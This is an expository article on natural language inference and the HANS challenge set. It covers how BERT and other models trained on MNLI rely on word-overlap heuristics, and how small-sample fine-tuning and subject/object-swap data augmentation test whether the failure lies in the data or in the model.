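# Small-Sample Fine-Tuning and Syntactic Data Augmentation against the HANS Heuristics

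## Natural language inference, HANS and the three heuristics

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence, the premise, makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, true. Language models that learn the task from a large crowdsourced corpus score well on test pairs from the same corpus. Many do so partly through a shortcut, answering that the hypothesis follows when it reuses the premise's words. HANS, a test set from 2019, exposes this shortcut with sentence pairs for which it gives the wrong answer. Researchers have since tried to correct the models by fine-tuning them on a small sample of the difficult pairs or by adding ordinary training sentences with the subject and object swapped. How quickly these methods work, and how well the improvement generalizes, is evidence about whether the models lacked the grammar they needed or their training data never showed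 that the task required it.

### The task and the corpus

The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" have the label entailment, because anyone who accepts the premise has to accept the hypothesis. If the two nouns in the premise are swapped, giving "The actor was paid by the judge", the same hypothesis no longer follows. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) open *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with these two pairs. Both pairs use the same words, so a reader can tell who paid whom only from the grammar.

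Standard NLI datasets label a hypothesis as entailment if it must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral otherwise. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), which studies how much one model's results vary between training runs, gives a training example of each. "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". If the speaker lives in Carrollton, "I have a house in Carrollton" is neutral, because the speaker may or may not own a house there.

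Those examples come from MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, on which nearly all the models in this literature learned the task. To build it, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and government documents. They asked a crowdworker to write three new sentences for each premise: one definitely correct if the premise is, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. In all, 387 people contributed. The sentences come already labeled, and the labels are balanced because every premise yields one hypothesis of each kind.

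The result has 392,702 training pairs from five of the genres, plus 20,000 pairs for development and 20,000 for testing. For the development and test pairs, four more workers each chose a label, and the majority of the five votes became the official label. The official label differed from the writer's on 5.6 per cent of these pairs. The training pairs have only the writer's label.

People who are paid to write sentences fall into habits that leave traces in the data. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It correctly labelled 53.9 per cent of MNLI's test pairs from the genres that also appear in training, whereas always giving the most common label would have scored 35.4 per cent. For example, words such as "no" and "never" were associated with contradiction.

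They found another habit in SNLI, an older Stanford corpus that other workers had written in the same way from image captions. There, 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, against 0.2 per cent of the neutral and contradicting ones, probably because the easiest way to write something true is to copy the premise and delete a few words. Gururangan and colleagues report a similar but milder trend in MNLI. Williams and colleagues could derive only 0.9 per cent of MNLI's hypotheses from their premises by deletion alone, compared with 2.5 per cent in SNLI. Overlapping pairs are therefore rare in MNLI, but what matters for a learner is how unevenly they are split between the labels.

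### Three shortcuts, and why the data reward them

McCoy and colleagues proposed that models trained on natural language inference data learn three heuristics, which are rules that give the right label often enough to help in training but fail on sentences that can be specified in advance.

A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic predicts entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, in any order. It would wrongly predict that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".

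The subsequence heuristic is stricter and applies only if the hypothesis is a contiguous sequence of words in the premise. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced", but it was the doctor who danced.

The constituent heuristic assumes that a premise entails any stretch of its words that forms a complete phrase or clause in its parse tree, the diagram that groups a sentence's words into larger units. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the complete clause "the artist slept", but it does not establish whether the artist slept.

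The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. A complete clause is always an unbroken stretch of words, and an unbroken stretch always consists of words from the premise. The reverse does not hold. In "The doctor near the actor danced", "the actor danced" is an unbroken stretch but not a constituent, because "the actor" belongs with "near".

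To see how often each heuristic would have given the correct label in training, McCoy and colleagues searched the MNLI training set for pairs to which it applies and counted their labels. Because the heuristics are nested, each row of the table includes the rows below it. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share in support |
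|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, recounted the lexical overlap cases in 391,722 of the training pairs and got nearly the same result, with 2,139 labeled entailment, 69 neutral and 172 contradiction.

The 261 contradicting pairs, or counterexamples, are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation and the hypothesis has none, like "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can get all of those right by adding a second crude rule, that a negation which disappears means contradiction, and keeping the overlap rule for everything else. The other 128 pairs require attention to structure. For example, "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is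 a subcategory of consistency". These 128 make up about 5 per cent of the overlapping pairs, which is close to the rate at which the validators overruled the writers' labels in the checked part of the corpus, so a learner would have trouble telling them from labelling mistakes.

The same arithmetic explains why the problem goes unnoticed on the ordinary test set. A model that answered "entailment" on every overlapping pair would be wrong on 261 of 392,702 training examples, less than 0.07 per cent. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 pairs contains about seven counterexamples, and failing all of them would lower accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

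These counts cover only pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so they do not measure what a model may learn from partial overlap.

The design of the models gave McCoy and colleagues another reason to expect the heuristics. A model that discards word order can use little besides word overlap. One that reads a sentence from left to right is prone to the subsequence heuristic, and one that follows a parse tree is prone to the constituent heuristic.

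### The construction of HANS

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a challenge set, a test set aimed at one suspected weakness rather than at sampling the whole task. McCoy and colleagues wrote sentence templates and had a program fill them with words. Each heuristic has ten subcases, five in which it gives the right label and five in which it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 pairs per subcase, there are 10,000 pairs per heuristic and 30,000 altogether, half of them entailed. One subsequence template has the premise "The N1 P the N2 V" and the hypothesis "The N2 V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. It produces the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran", which does not entail the hypothesis "The actor ran". Many subcases have more than one version, so a modifier may attach to the subject in some pairs and to the object in others.

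The entailed half of HANS exposes models that reject everything, and several of its subcases closely resemble a non-entailed one. "Certainly the lawyers resigned" entails that the lawyers resigned, but "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not entail that the artists saw the authors. Similarly, "The president remembered that the actors performed" entails that the actors performed, but "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" does not entail that the lawyer saw the banker. A model has to account for how "certainly", "probably", "remembered" and "said" affect whether the clause that follows is entailed.

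Because the heuristics are nested, McCoy and colleagues designed the test cases for each heuristic to exclude the narrower ones. No lexical overlap hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of its premise, and no subsequence hypothesis is a constituent of its premise. A model that relied only on the constituent heuristic would therefore fail only the non-entailed constituent cases, while one that relied on lexical overlap would fail all 15 non-entailed subcases.

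HANS is also designed to keep models from rejecting a hypothesis through common sense alone. If the premise were "The student read the book" and the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis without looking at the premise, because books do not read. Most of the vocabulary therefore comes from an existing list in which every noun is a plausible subject of every verb and a plausible object of every transitive verb. Where a template needed other words, they were chosen by hand with the same aim. This is why HANS sentences involve people such as doctors, lawyers, actors and senators, who can all see, help and advise one another.

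McCoy and colleagues also controlled for verb knowledge by using only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in every sentence pattern the template needs. To see that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", a reader must know that "believed" can take a whole clause as its object. A model trained only on examples where "believed" takes a noun object would fail because it lacked this knowledge, not because it followed a heuristic.

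### Scoring three labels on two

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, while a model trained on MNLI predicts one of three. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction in HANS because the line between them is often unclear for these sentences. For example, the premise might be "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". The actor may also have helped the judge, which would make the pair neutral. But a reader would normally infer from the premise that he did not, and annotators might well label the pair a contradiction.

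To score a model, they took whichever of the three labels it rated highest and counted neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the neutral and contradiction scores and comparing the sum with the entailment score made little difference, because the models nearly always put more than half of the probability on one label. Merging the two labels in the training data did not help either. BERT, the strongest model they tested, then scored 0.04, 0.02 and 0.20 on the non-entailed cases of the three heuristics.

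Overall accuracy on HANS is easy to misread. The two labels are equally common, so it equals the mean of the accuracies on entailed and non-entailed cases, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. A score slightly above 0.5 can therefore come from near-perfect accuracy on one label and near-zero accuracy on the other. Accuracy on non-entailed cases alone can also mislead, because a model can raise it just by answering "non-entailment" more often. The two-label average, which is the mean of the two accuracies within whichever group of cases is being examined, guards against this.

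### The 2019 baseline

McCoy and colleagues tested four models that represent sentences in different ways, all trained on MNLI. DA (Decomposable Attention) matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis without using their order. ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) runs a recurrent network over each sentence in both directions. SPINN (Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network) combines words into phrases by following a parse tree supplied with the input. BERT is a Transformer, a network that relates all the words of its input to one another through attention. Unlike the other three, it was pretrained on a large body of general text, mainly by predicting hidden words, before it was fine-tuned on MNLI.

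| Model | MNLI test | Entailed: lexical | Entailed: subseq. | Entailed: const. | Non-entailed: lexical | Non-entailed: subseq. | Non-entailed: const. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| ESIM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SPINN | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| BERT | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

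All four models scored far above chance (one in three) on MNLI but labelled almost every HANS example "entailment". BERT's accuracy on the whole of HANS, averaged over the two labels, is about 0.55.

SPINN scored slightly higher than DA and ESIM on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent cases. All three models had the same training data, so McCoy and colleagues (2019) took this lead as a sign that MNLI contains some signal against the heuristics, which a model with parse trees can exploit. But SPINN did worse on the entailed cases, and its average over the two labels was 0.51 on subsequence, the same as for DA and ESIM, and 0.52 on constituent, against 0.50 for both. Most of SPINN's lead could come from answering "entailment" slightly less often, whether or not the premise entails the hypothesis.

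BERT fails more on some subcases than on others, so the breakdown by subcase is more informative than the averages. The table gives one example of each non-entailed subcase and BERT's accuracy on that subcase.

| Heuristic | Construction | Premise | Hypothesis (does not follow) | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Subject/object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0.00 |
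| | Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 0.25 |
| | Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 0.18 |
| | Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 0.39 |
| | Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0.00 |
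| Subsequence | Clause as object (NP/S) | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 0.02 |
| | Prepositional phrase on subject | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 0.06 |
| | Relative clause on subject | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 0.01 |
| | Shortened relative clause (MV/RR) | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0.00 |
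| | Verb without its object (NP/Z) | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 0.10 |
| Constituent | Clause under a preposition | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 0.50 |
| | Clause outside it | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0.00 |
| | Clause under a verb | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 0.22 |
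| | Disjunction | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 0.01 |
| | Adverb | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 0.08 |

BERT's score of zero on the subject/object swap is the most striking result, since no construction in the set is simpler. Its 0.39 on non-entailed conjunctions is only weak evidence of success, because BERT also rejected 23 per cent of the entailed ones, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" with the hypothesis "The secretaries saw the actors". Averaged over both labels, its accuracy on conjunctions is 0.58. BERT did better on the constituent cases than on the subsequence cases, even though the constituent heuristic is the narrowest of the three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that their subsequence sentences may just be harder, or that BERT may follow a broad heuristic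 and make exceptions for some special cases.

These results date from 2019, and their second decimal place is unreliable because each model was trained only once. BERT scored 0.16 on the non-entailed lexical overlap cases, whereas the 100 baseline training runs in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) gave 0.28. The general pattern has held up for models trained in the same way. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), Min, Yang and Wein fine-tuned BERT on MNLI ten times. The models averaged 0.84 on MNLI and 0.52 on HANS, and predicted "entailment" for 94.7 per cent of HANS pairs. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding such shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that ordinary fine-tuning gives 84.6 per cent on MNLI, 52.4 on HANS and 9.5 on the non-entailed lexical overlap cases, with a spread of almost ten points around the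 last figure.

In the same 2025 experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a larger model prompted without any fine-tuning on MNLI, scored 0.91 on MNLI and 0.82 on HANS. HANS had been public for years and may have been in GPT-4o's pretraining data, so the 0.82 is not clean evidence of grammatical skill. Still, it shows that not all language models fail almost completely on HANS.

### How people do on the same sentences

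Some HANS sentences are also hard for people, and a test that people fail would be of little use for judging machines. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They split HANS into 114 finer categories, took 20 examples from each and collected five judgments per example. They also asked every participant ten control questions with obvious answers, and excluded the 105 of 200 people who got any of these wrong. The remaining 95 judged 76 per cent of the HANS pairs correctly. Three linguists who had not heard of the project reached 97 per cent.

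On HANS, Mechanical Turk workers were right on 75 per cent of the entailed pairs and 77 per cent of the non-entailed ones. Workers from the same marketplace had scored 92 per cent on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is clearly harder for untrained readers. If the workers had relied on overlap, their two HANS scores would have been far apart, as the models' scores were. People may still stumble over particular constructions in the way the heuristics predict, and psycholinguists have found that they do for some of the subsequence sentences. For example, after reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people answer yes when asked whether Jerry played the violin.

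### Two explanations

Models like BERT fail where linguists are nearly perfect. The data-gap explanation is that BERT already extracts the grammatical information it needs, but MNLI has too few examples to show that this information matters for the task. Min and colleagues (2020) call this the Missed Connection Hypothesis. In its favour, McCoy and colleagues point out that the same pretrained BERT does well on subject–verb agreement tests, which require telling subject from object, yet scored zero on the subject/object swap.

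The model-limit explanation, or Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, holds that the model lacks the grammatical information or cannot use it. This is true of DA by design. It ignores word order, so no amount of data can teach it that "The lawyer saw the actor" differs from "The actor saw the lawyer". Whether it is true of BERT is an open question, and the two explanations predict different gains from adding a few examples.

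Both explanations can be right about the same model. As Min and colleagues note, BERT may have learned some parts of syntax but failed to apply them to inference, and may never have learned others, so the right explanation may differ from one construction to the next.

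## Fine-tuning on a small sample of the challenge data

A handful of counterexamples should fix most of the errors if the data-gap explanation is right, and very few if the model-limit explanation is. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) turns this reasoning into a test that works with any challenge set. The name comes from medicine, because the researcher gives the model a small dose of the challenge set, as if it were a pathogen, and observes how well the model adapts. Inoculation prompting, described in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) and *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), is a newer and different technique in which trainers deliberately bring out an unwanted behaviour during training, for instance behind a special marker, and leave the marker out afterwards so that the behaviour does not appear.

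### The procedure

Liu and colleagues start with a model already trained on an ordinary corpus such as MNLI. They test it on the ordinary test set and on the challenge set, where they expect a much lower score.

Next they split the challenge data into a training part and a test part, so that the model is never tested on an example it trained on. They draw 1,000 examples at random from the training part, then take smaller samples from those, so that the sample of 5 is part of the sample of 100, which is part of the 1,000. If the samples were drawn separately, a higher score at 100 than at 5 could partly reflect a luckier choice of examples.

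For each sample size, they continue training the original model on the challenge examples alone. After each pass through the sample, they check accuracy on the original corpus's development set, halve the learning rate if accuracy has not improved, and stop after five passes without improvement. They use the original development set to decide when to stop so that no further challenge examples influence training decisions and so that they can see whether the model is forgetting what it learned before. They then score the fine-tuned model on both test sets.

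Liu and colleagues tried several starting learning rates for each sample size and reported the challenge score of whichever rate did best on the challenge set. Their figures are therefore closer to the best score a sample of that size can achieve than to the score a researcher who had to fix the learning rate in advance would get.

They call the difference between the model's scores on the two test sets, before any fine-tuning on challenge data, the performance gap. The share of the gap that fine-tuning closes is then:

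share closed = (challenge score after − challenge score before) ÷ (original score before − challenge score before)

BERT, for example, reached about 84 per cent on MNLI and 55 per cent on HANS, a gap of 29 points. If fine-tuning on a small sample of HANS examples raised the HANS score to 81, the model would gain 26 of the 29 points and close about 90 per cent of the gap. If the score rose only to 70, it would gain 15 points and close 52 per cent. The formula does not include the MNLI score after fine-tuning, so a model could close the whole gap while falling from 84 to 60 on MNLI. The procedure therefore ends with a test on both sets.

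### Three outcomes and their diagnoses

Liu and colleagues distinguish three clear outcomes and attach a diagnosis to each.

If the performance gap closes and the score on the original test holds up, researchers conclude that the challenge set did not reveal a weakness in that family of models. The original training data probably lacked diversity, which is the data-gap explanation.

If neither score changes, they conclude that the challenge set has revealed a fundamental weakness of the model (the model-limit explanation), since it could not adapt even after some exposure to the challenge data.

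If the score on the original test set falls, the diagnosis is less definite, whatever happens on the challenge set. Fine-tuning has fitted the model to data that conflict with the original data in some way. The two datasets may have different proportions of each label, or a pattern may predict the label in one but not in the other.

Liu and colleagues add that real results can lie between these cases, and that the dataset and the model can both be at fault. The method also needs reasonably balanced labels. If nearly all the challenge examples have one label, the model will learn to always predict that label, which raises its score on the challenge data but ruins its score on the original data. This is why they left out a set of antonym pairs in which every example is a contradiction.

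### Results on six challenge sets

Liu and colleagues applied the method to six challenge sets, none of them HANS. Five came from a suite of "stress tests" for NLI that Aakanksha Naik and colleagues had built automatically in 2018, four of them by altering existing MNLI pairs. Liu and colleagues used these to test ESIM and DA, two of the models that McCoy and colleagues later ran on HANS. The sixth, Adversarial SQuAD, tests reading comprehension. It adds a misleading sentence to the end of passages from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. For example, one question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the added sentence is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." On this set they tested BiDAF and QANet, two neural networks for question answering.

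| Challenge set | What it changes | Share of the gap closed | Score on the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Over 90% by ESIM with 100 examples | Holds |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Over 90% by ESIM with 100 examples | Holds |
| Spelling errors | Misspells a word, e.g. "ordets" for "orders" | Little | Holds |
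| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | Little | Holds |
| Numerical reasoning | Uses pairs about quantities | All, with 100 examples (ESIM) or 750 (DA) | Falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Adds a misleading sentence to the passage | Over 60% by BiDAF with 400 examples | Falls by about 7% |

The word-overlap and negation results are the clearest. A hundred examples are less than 0.03 per cent of MNLI's training set. DA also recovered quickly. Liu and colleagues conclude that these two sets are hard mainly because of gaps in MNLI that a model can easily fill.

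The word-overlap result should not be extended to HANS. The stress test adds a phrase that is always true to an ordinary hypothesis, which leaves the label unchanged and, as McCoy and colleagues point out, lowers the overlap between the two sentences. DA ignores word order and still recovers on this test, so passing it cannot require attention to word order. A model probably needs only to learn to ignore "and true is true", but ignoring a phrase cannot solve the subject/object swap in HANS.

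Of the two sets on which fine-tuning failed, the spelling set gives stronger evidence of a limit in ESIM. Before any fine-tuning, ESIM scored only 2.5 points lower on length mismatch than on the original test, so it had little to recover. Liu and colleagues suspected that ESIM might fail on misspellings because it handles words as whole units, so they built a version that also reads the letters of each word. It did no better, which suggests that the problem goes beyond how ESIM represents single words.

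### The numerical-reasoning shortcut

ESIM closed the whole gap on numerical reasoning with 100 examples. Naik and colleagues had concluded that models could not reason about numbers, and Liu and colleagues thought it unlikely that ESIM had learned to do so from so few examples. They looked for an easier way to pass and found that three rules classify most of the set without any arithmetic. It has 7,596 pairs, 2,532 with each label, and the rules apply in this order:

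1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction. This covers 1,235 pairs and is right every time.
2. If the hypothesis contains one of the phrases, answer neutral. This covers 2,664 pairs and is right on 2,532 of them.
3. In the remaining 3,697 pairs the phrase occurs only in the premise. Answer entailment, which is right on 2,466.

Together the rules get 6,233 pairs right, or 82 per cent. One of the pairs they miss has the premise that Tim has 350 pounds of cement and the hypothesis that he has less than 750 pounds. The hypothesis follows from the premise, but the second rule labels the pair neutral because the hypothesis contains "less than".

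Rules like these also explain the damage to the original score. In ordinary text, "more than" in a hypothesis does not make it neutral, so a model that has learned the rule will misjudge MNLI pairs. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that when a model recovers quickly on a challenge set but gets worse on the original test, the challenge set probably covers one narrow aspect of the phenomenon. The same applies to Adversarial SQuAD, where the misleading sentence always comes last. Jia and Liang, who created that set, had already shown that a model trained on it can do well by learning to ignore the final sentence.

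Quick recovery therefore has two possible explanations. The model may already have had the ability and needed only a hint that the task calls for it, or the challenge set may contain a pattern simple enough to learn from a hundred examples. A lower score on the original test favours the second explanation, but an unchanged score does not rule it out, since a shortcut may apply only to sentences that never occur in the original data.

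### Retraining on all thirty HANS subcases

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to MNLI. They generated these from the same thirty subcases as HANS but included no pair that appears in HANS itself. The additions equal about 8 per cent of the original training set and are 300 times as many as the 100 examples that ESIM needed on the word-overlap test. McCoy and colleagues retrained each model on the combined data instead of continuing to train a finished model on the new examples alone. The table shows accuracy on HANS after retraining, and MNLI test accuracy before and after.

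| Model | Entailed: lexical | Entailed: subseq. | Entailed: const. | Non-entailed: lexical | Non-entailed: subseq. | Non-entailed: const. | MNLI before | MNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| SPINN | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67.0% | 63.9% |
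| BERT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 84.4% |

BERT and ESIM went from failing nearly all the non-entailed cases to near-perfect scores on all cases. Neither lost accuracy on MNLI, and their 0.3-point gains there are too small to mean much.

DA ignores word order, and its results illustrate a real model limit in this kind of test. Its two-label average on the lexical overlap cases is only 0.60 even after 30,000 examples. It reaches 1.00 on the non-entailed constituent cases, but these usually depend on a single word, such as "unless", "or" or "probably", that a model can spot in any position. DA also lost more than six points on MNLI with the extra data, the largest loss of the four models.

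BERT's perfect scores rule out one strong form of the model-limit explanation, that BERT cannot tell these sentences apart however many it sees. The data-gap explanation also requires that BERT had the grammatical information before it saw any HANS-like pair. The scores don't establish this, because a model can learn a good deal from scratch with 1,000 examples per subcase. ESIM, which had no pretraining, reached the same scores. Recovery after 50 or 100 examples would be much better evidence that a model already had the knowledge.

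### The missing recovery curve for HANS

McCoy and colleagues leave open how many counterexamples a model needs. No published study seems to measure how recovery on HANS varies with fine-tuning on a few dozen to a few hundred HANS examples. The small-sample test in its original form has therefore apparently never been run on HANS, where it would bear most directly on the two explanations.

The closest fine-tuning experiment is in *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019), which studied dative alternation, the choice between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". One of its premises is "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy some of their land". If the hypothesis stops after "Italy", it means that the allies have promised to lend out Italy itself, which contradicts the premise. Like the subsequence cases in HANS, this hypothesis is an unbroken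 stretch of the premise, and BERT trained on MNLI made the mistake that the subsequence heuristic predicts. It classified 99.9 per cent of the entailed pairs correctly, but only 2.3 per cent of the contradictions.

Rozen and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on up to 4,000 such pairs. They built the training and test pairs from different sentence templates, and repeated the experiment five times with different splits. Accuracy on the contradictions rose to about 90 per cent, similar to accuracy on the entailed pairs, while the MNLI score fell by about 2 per cent. They interpreted this as evidence of a gap in MNLI. The result gives some support to the data-gap explanation of HANS, but 4,000 examples is still far more than Liu and colleagues found sufficient for word overlap and negation.

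The nearest thing to a recovery curve for HANS comes from in-context learning, in which the examples are part of the model's input and its parameters stay fixed. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports the HANS accuracy of a 530-billion-parameter language model against the number of solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose substantially with more examples when they came from the same mix of types as the test pairs, but fell with more examples when they were of a different type from the pair under test. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, did not do significantly better than chance with any number of examples. The dependence on matching types is a reason for caution about any recovery curve on HANS, because the curve's shape would depend on which subcases the sample contained.

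### Later uses in question answering and table reasoning

Researchers working on other tasks have used the procedure mostly to find out whether recovery is genuine and what drawbacks it has. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, returned to Adversarial SQuAD with ELECTRA, a small pretrained model. To control for the shortcut in that set, they made a second version with the sentences of each passage shuffled, so that the misleading sentence could appear anywhere. They report F1, which measures how much the predicted answer overlaps with the correct one.

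Before fine-tuning, the model scored 86.3 on SQuAD, 71.0 on Adversarial SQuAD and 69.1 on the shuffled version. Fine-tuning on 700 randomly chosen adversarial examples raised its Adversarial SQuAD score to 81.3, closing 67 per cent of the gap to its original SQuAD score. Its shuffled score rose only to 73.9, closing 28 per cent of the gap. With larger samples, the shuffled score levelled off and then declined. So a large part of the apparent recovery depended on the position of the misleading sentence.

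Chen and Tanrikulu got better results by choosing the examples more carefully. They tracked how much the model's score on each example varied over five rounds of training and fine-tuned on the 500 most variable ones. This gave 83.4 on Adversarial SQuAD and 76.0 on the shuffled version. Their method lowered scores on other benchmarks more than random sampling did, although they claim the opposite. The score on SQuAD fell to 83.6 with the selected examples and 84.2 with the random ones, and the score on a separate set of trivia questions fell to 46.9 and 48.0 respectively. The paper also does not mention removing the fine-tuning examples from the challenge set before testing, so some of the recovery may come from questions that the model had already trained on.

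In table reasoning, the premise is a table, such as the information box beside a Wikipedia article, and the model judges whether a sentence follows from it. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, edited the tables so that they contradicted the real world. For example, the table for the album *Breakfast in America* gives a release date of 29 March 1979, which contradicts the hypothesis that the album came out at the end of 1979. Changing the month to December makes the hypothesis true. RoBERTa, a pretrained model closely related to BERT, was right on only 44 per cent of the test examples whose label had changed in this way. Training on 100 edited examples raised this to 50 per cent, and training on 300 raised it to 52, but accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 75 per cent to 70 and then 67. The same team found a similar tradeoff when they edited the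 hypotheses instead of the tables.

The accuracy lost on the ordinary test depends partly on the mix of examples. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, used the same table corpus with five kinds of edited hypothesis, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on 500 examples of one kind at a time. Training on negated hypotheses raised accuracy on them from 46.9 to 71.9 per cent, closing 97 per cent of the gap, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test from 72.7 to 66.9. Training on changed place names raised accuracy on place names by 16 points and lowered it on the ordinary test by 17. Training on paraphrased hypotheses did not improve accuracy on paraphrases. When they instead mixed 500 examples of each kind into one training set, the ordinary score barely changed, at 72.6, and accuracy on the edited sets rose by an average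 of 8.5 points. The mixture may have done less harm because a shortcut that works for one kind of edit is of little use on the other four.

This also seems to be the latest study to use the method on large language models, with none found from 2025 or 2026. Fine-tuning on the mixed examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and of the open model Mistral-7B, but not that of the much smaller Flan-T5-L. The team also tried replacing fine-tuning with a prompt that explained one kind of edit and gave solved examples of it. With a prompt about misspelt characters, GPT-3.5 averaged 67 per cent over the five edited sets, against 58 with instructions alone. A prompt with solved examples of the ordinary, unedited kind already brought it to 64, so only about three points of the gain came from seeing the edit.

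### What recovery establishes

Recovery shows that a model can fit the distribution of the challenge set. To conclude that the model has learned the construction, a researcher also has to assume that nothing simpler would produce the same score. That assumption can easily fail, as the numerical rules and the position of the misleading sentence in Adversarial SQuAD show.

A model can also label HANS pairs correctly by simpler routes. When a plain active premise such as "The lawyer saw the actor" is paired with a hypothesis made of exactly the same words, the right answer in HANS is always non-entailment, because the set never repeats the premise as the hypothesis. A model that learns this pattern can get every subject/object swap right without comparing who saw whom. Passive premises are harder because HANS has both entailed and non-entailed ones, but a model still needs only to check whether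 the two sentences start with the same noun, and answer non-entailment if they do. McCoy and colleagues accept that their perfect scores are compatible with memorised templates, so they went on to withhold some subcases from training.

Rozen and colleagues found the same difference between fitting and learning with numbers. BERT seemed to master comparisons with "more than" and "less than" after about 10,000 examples, which by the reasoning of Liu and colleagues would point to a gap in MNLI. But when all the training numbers were between 30 and 49, accuracy on numbers from other ranges stayed below 70 per cent even after 20,000 examples. They concluded that BERT had mostly memorised particular pairs of numbers, and that the weakness was in the model rather than in MNLI.

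A failure to recover is also weaker evidence than the original diagnosis implies. The sample may have been too small, or training may have stopped too early because the stopping rule depends on performance on the original development set, which need not improve while the model adapts to the challenge data. DA's failure on lexical overlap is convincing because its design explains the failure and 30,000 examples did not help. BERT has no comparable design flaw, so if it failed to recover after a few hundred examples, it would be unclear whether it lacked the grammar or had seen too few examples to apply it.

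## Adding MNLI sentences with subject and object swapped

A model trained on HANS-like pairs may score well on HANS only because it has learned the templates. Min and colleagues therefore took ordinary sentences from MNLI, swapped the subject and the object, and added at most 1,215 of the resulting pairs to the training set. These sentences differ from HANS in vocabulary and structure. They also illustrate a single construction, so if BERT gets better at relative clauses or prepositional phrases too, it cannot have learned those from the added examples.

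### What each explanation predicts

If the data-gap explanation is right, a few examples of one construction should be enough to raise accuracy on that construction and on others. If the model-limit explanation is right, BERT should need many examples, and training on swapped sentences should improve accuracy on little else.

The prediction about other constructions is more informative, because a few hundred examples could also teach BERT the shallow rule that a hypothesis does not follow if it has exactly the premise's words in a new order. A lack of transfer would be harder to interpret. BERT might represent the grammar of relative clauses and still learn from the added examples only that swaps matter.

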